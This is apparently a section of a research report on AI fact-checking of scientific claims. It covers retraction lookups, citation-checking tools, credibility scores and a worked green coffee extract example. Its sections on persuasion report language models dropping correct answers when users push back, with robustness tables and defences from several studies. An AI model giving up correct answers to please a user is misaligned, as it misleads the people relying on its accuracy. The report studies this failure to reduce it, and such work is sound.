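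Researchers could do a similar count for chatbots by collecting the references from many answers to ordinary health questions and looking up each journal. They should report the results separately for several journal lists, because the Flemish figures varied so much with the list used. They should also record what each article contributed to the answer, since a predatory-journal article could do great harm if it is the only source for a treatment but does little if it repeats a well-established fact.

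## Tests of remedies

Thelwall found that models without internet access recall few retractions, but a system that looks papers up in a database doesn't depend on the model's memory. The standard database is Retraction Watch's. Crossref, an organisation that registers articles for publishers, acquired it in September 2023 and made it public, and Retraction Watch still updates it every working day.

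### Looking up retractions

The lookup relies on the DOI, a permanent code that identifies a published document. *Retraction Watch*, Crossref's guide to the data, describes fields in each entry for the DOI of the original paper, the DOI of the notice, the date, the reasons and the type of notice. A program searches for a reference's DOI among those of the original papers and, if it finds a match, reads the type and the reasons. The type matters because the notice may be only a correction, or the journal may have reinstated the paper.

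Programs can also query Crossref's online service, where the record of a retraction notice links to the retracted paper. In an example from Crossref, the notice and the paper have different DOIs, so a program that looked for this link in the paper's own record would miss the retraction.

If an entry has no DOI, the program can try the paper's PubMed number or match its title and year, which is less exact. When Gracia matched retracted papers to a training collection by title and year, 145 of 150 checked matches were right. Crossref also warns that the data on expressions of concern are less complete than those on retractions, so a paper without a match may still be under suspicion.

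The lookup seems to work well for older retractions. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, flagged 392 of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years before Gracia's check. But Gracia drew these papers from Retraction Watch's database, so the check couldn't measure how many retractions that database lacks. Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, avoids calling the database comprehensive because people have to compile it by hand, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) reports that many databases mark retractions inconsistently.

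Preprints often escape the lookup because they have their own DOIs. Avissar-Whiting (2022), in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, found 30 preprints on three large servers whose journal versions were listed in Retraction Watch's database. Only 11 carried a clear notice. These were the easy cases, because the servers had already linked each preprint to its journal article. Among preprints more than two years old, 45% to 74% had such a link, depending on the server, though some of the rest may never have appeared in a journal. Preprint servers can also withdraw papers, but *Europe PMC in 2023*, which describes a large index of biomedical literature, notes that no central service collects these withdrawals.

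Other copies are on personal websites and in online repositories. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, a study of Covid-19 papers, found that a high proportion of retracted articles remained available without a warning. A system that finds such a copy has to match it to the journal article before it can check for a retraction.

A lookup misses retractions that happen after it is run. Avissar-Whiting calculated that retracted papers published after 2014 were retracted an average of 678 days after publication. A fact-checker that stores its verdicts therefore needs to repeat the lookup periodically.

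In 2025, several companies told MIT Technology Review how their research tools handled retractions. Consensus had started combining data from publishers, web crawling and Retraction Watch. Elicit removed papers that OpenAlex flagged. Ai2 said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers, and Perplexity said only that it never claims to be 100% accurate. When the magazine repeated its test, Consensus did much better, though some retracted papers still got through. The new data probably helped. Labenbacher and colleagues got a poor result from Consensus, but they tested its July 2025 version, which may predate the improvement.

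The lookup takes little work, but removing every retracted paper it finds has two drawbacks. A user who already has one of the papers gets no warning, and some of the removed findings may be sound. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, the notices cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. Keeping each paper with a label that gives the reason for its retraction would avoid both problems.

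A stricter system might also distrust papers that cite retracted work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) tested this idea on about 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 683 of the 218,561 papers that cited at least one retracted paper (0.31%), compared with 0.035% of the others. The risk is about nine times as high, but a checker that rejected every paper citing retracted work would discard about 320 papers for each later retraction it caught. It would also miss the 84% of later retractions that involved papers citing no retracted work. Some of the discarded papers may rely on retracted results, but a citation alone doesn't show that.

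### Checking what a reference supports

A genuine, unretracted reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, cites a 2017 review in which Scott Mogull estimated that 14.5% of quotations in medical articles misreport their source. Most of these are major errors, such as citing a paper that contradicts the claim.

Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, looks for such errors in a manuscript. It first searches public databases for each reference. If a reference has no DOI or similar code, the program compares up to 10 candidates by title, authors, year and venue, and accepts the best match if it is close enough. It then checks DOIs against Retraction Watch's data and downloads any cited papers that are freely available. Finally, it selects the sections most relevant to each citing sentence, and a small language model, Qwen3 8B, checks whether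 those sections support the sentence.

The last step needs the full text, which Samsonau expects to be available for about 30 of the 50 references in a typical paper. The first run on such a paper takes up to 30 minutes.

Samsonau reports that the program found 67 of the 68 errors (98.5%) he inserted into a set of 30 papers. All 68 were citations with no entry in the bibliography or broken links to other parts of the manuscript. The result therefore doesn't measure any of the checks described above or show how often the program would catch an invented reference, a retracted paper or a misreported finding.

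False alarms were a serious problem in the version Samsonau tested. The program completed its checks on 27 papers and raised 1,755 warnings, about 65 per paper. Three-quarters of these were for references it could not find. Samsonau used another language model, Claude Sonnet, to rate 379 of the warnings. It rated 14% as correct, 60% as false alarms and 26% as uncertain.

Most of the false alarms involved references without DOIs, which the program looked up with a simple title search. Samsonau has since replaced that search with the comparison of candidates. This should reduce false alarms, but he does not give a new rate for the same papers.

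The program also gives each source a reliability score from 0 to 1. A retracted paper scores 0 whatever the reason for the retraction, so the program treats a duplicate of a sound trial like a fabricated one. A source loses 0.15 for each retracted paper it cites, up to 0.30. Journals rarely retract papers that cite retracted work, so this penalty seems too large unless the source depends on the retracted result.

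### Training models to resist persuasion

Checking references doesn't help when a user offers only an argument or a job title. Huang and colleagues therefore tried to train models to resist persuasion. For each of six models, they collected 500 cases in which the model had given a correct answer and then abandoned it under pressure. They used 400 cases to train the model to identify the persuasion tactic and keep its answer, and the other 100 to test it.

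They also tested a simpler defence, a prompt that told the untrained model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The table gives robustness scores, where 100% means no regressive flips.

| Model | No defence | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
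| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

For GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B, the prompt alone produced most of the improvement. For the Llama models, the prompt worked much better than training, which left both below 14%. The reason for this difference is unclear. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the other models with a different method, which may partly explain GPT-4o-mini's higher score.

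The robustness scores are also higher than the share of answers that were right at the end. After training, Mistral 7B answered 91.9% of the questions correctly before any persuasion, then abandoned a correct answer on 20.7% of all questions. That leaves about 71% correct, but its robustness score is 79.3% because questions it got wrong from the start can't count as regressive flips.

A larger problem is that the persuasive messages always argue against a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. The main results include no test of whether the trained models still accept valid corrections. GPT-4o-mini may have learned to recognise bad arguments or to reject all arguments. The test by Tan and colleagues, which includes both corrective and misleading arguments, could distinguish these possibilities. The prompt has the same weakness, because it instructs the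 model to keep its correct answers without identifying which ones are correct.

### Giving the model room to reason

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of flip and found that their balance depended on how long the model's reply could be. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers. A scripted user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model wrote a reply of limited length and chose its final answer.

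The table shows results for three pairings of a model with a question set. MMLU covers many academic subjects, and ARC covers school science.

| Model and questions | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
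| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

When given more room, the models corrected far more of their mistakes, and they abandoned a clearly larger share of their right answers in only one of the three cases. The user's objection contained no information, so the improvement must have come from the models working through the question again.

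Whether an objection improves accuracy also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k.

Qwen3-4B started with 66.0% of its MMLU answers right, so with long replies the change was

0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ 5.7 points.

The gain disappears when the model's starting accuracy, a, reaches c / (c + k), which is about 76% here. A model that starts above that level loses more right answers than it gains. A fourth model, OLMo-2 7B, started slightly above its own break-even point on ARC, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though a drop that small could be chance.

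Lee also looked for a common cause of the two kinds of flip in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A simple classifier learned to predict from these numbers which wrong answers a model would correct. The same classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after accounting for the model's confidence, but only when replies were short. This suggests that a model with little room to reason has a general tendency to switch answers, while a model with more room switches for reasons that depend on the question.

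Another of Lee's experiments shows why resistance to persuasion is a poor goal by itself. Altering Qwen3-4B's activations to make it keep its answers lowered the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change. The model had to answer without reasoning, so the trade-off may be smaller when it can reason. Huang and colleagues' trained models could have the same problem.

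Longer replies take more computing time, and their benefit may not extend to fake research. In Lee's tests, the models have at most 8 billion parameters and the user objects without giving a reason, whereas a fabricated study would give the model false information to reason from. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step, it became better at resisting most fallacies but not appeals to authority.

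### Labels and credibility scores

A label can give a model information that it cannot get by reasoning. In Gracia's test with EU law, labels showing which passage was the correction helped even on questions that a model had previously got wrong, raising the share of those cases in which the models chose the corrected version from 48% to 91%. Gracia put the labels in the prompt and did not test whether adding them to training data would help.

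Credibility-weighted retrieval goes further by ranking trustworthy documents higher. A simple version multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score. Suppose the fake scurvy paper, Marlow (2021), has a relevance of 0.94 and a sound textbook chapter has 0.70. Under sciwrite-lint's rules, a document scores 0.9 if the databases list it and the full text is available, before any deductions. If someone has posted Marlow's paper online with a DOI, the results are

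Marlow: 0.94 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85
textbook: 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The fake paper still ranks first, and its score would fall to zero only after a retraction. Such weighting works against papers already known to be bad, but a new hoax or paper-mill article can pass unless it fails another check.

Samsonau suggests that AI systems could leave papers with low overall scores out of their searches, but he has not tested this. The 27 ordinary papers had an average score of 0.254 and a maximum of 0.533, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have removed most of them.

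RECOVERY, a large randomised trial of Covid-19 treatments, received 0.278 on an experimental part of the score that rates a paper's contribution to science. LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor that other laboratories failed to reproduce, received 0.281. Samsonau acknowledges that the method underrates clinical trials. A fact-checker that ranked medical evidence by these scores could lose some of its best sources.

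Neither Samsonau nor Gracia measured how many false claims such a system would block and how much sound evidence it would lose. By Zhuang and colleagues' estimates, a simple filter that removed every journal flagged by their screening program would exclude 38% of the questionable journals and about 3% of the sound ones, which gives a rough idea of both effects. To measure the effect on verdicts, researchers could check the same true and false claims with and without the filter and count how many verdicts of each kind change.

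### A worked case: green coffee extract

Suppose a user asks whether green coffee extract reduces obesity and cites a clinical trial. The best-known retracted paper on the subject is a 2012 trial by Vinson, Burnham and Nagendran, with 16 overweight participants. In the 2014 retraction notice, two of the researchers said the study's sponsors could not assure the validity of the data. Because the findings depend on that data, a fact-checker should give the trial no weight.

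The next step is to look for independent evidence. *The Use of Green Coffee Extract as a Weight Loss Supplement* (Onakpoya, Terry and Ernst, 2010) combined three randomised trials. People who took the extract weighed 2.47 kg less on average than people who took a placebo (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 4.23 kg). The analysis came out two years before the retracted trial, so it can't depend on that trial. However, all the trials had a high risk of bias and their results differed considerably. Onakpoya and colleagues called the results promising but asked for more rigorous trials.

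A later review, *The Beneficial Effects of Principal Polyphenols from Green Tea, Coffee, Wine*, repeats the 2.47 kg figure. A checker that treated this as a second finding would count the same trials twice. The review also describes a separate eight-week trial of 64 obese women, in which both groups lost weight but the group taking the extract lost more.

Newer meta-analyses need the same care, because they could include the retracted trial. *Chlorogenic acid in green bean coffee on body weight* lists many kinds of excluded study, such as animal studies and conference abstracts, but not retracted papers. A checker should therefore look up each included trial before relying on the combined result.

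The wording of the claim also matters, because evidence of modest weight loss is weaker support for saying that the extract "reduces obesity". A person who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 100 kg has a body mass index of 34.6. Losing 2.47 kg would lower it to 33.7, still well above 30, the usual threshold for obesity.

The retraction weakens the evidence for the extract, but it doesn't settle whether the extract works. Without the trial, the likelihood of the claim depends on the independent evidence. To call the claim false, a checker would need evidence against it, such as large, well-run trials that found no meaningful difference.

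A reasonable verdict on the evidence above would be: "This claim is unproven. The 2012 trial doesn't support it, because the trial's sponsors could not vouch for the data and the paper has been retracted. Some other trials found modest weight loss, but the three combined in a 2010 analysis all had a high risk of bias. These other trials don't show that green coffee extract is an effective treatment for obesity."
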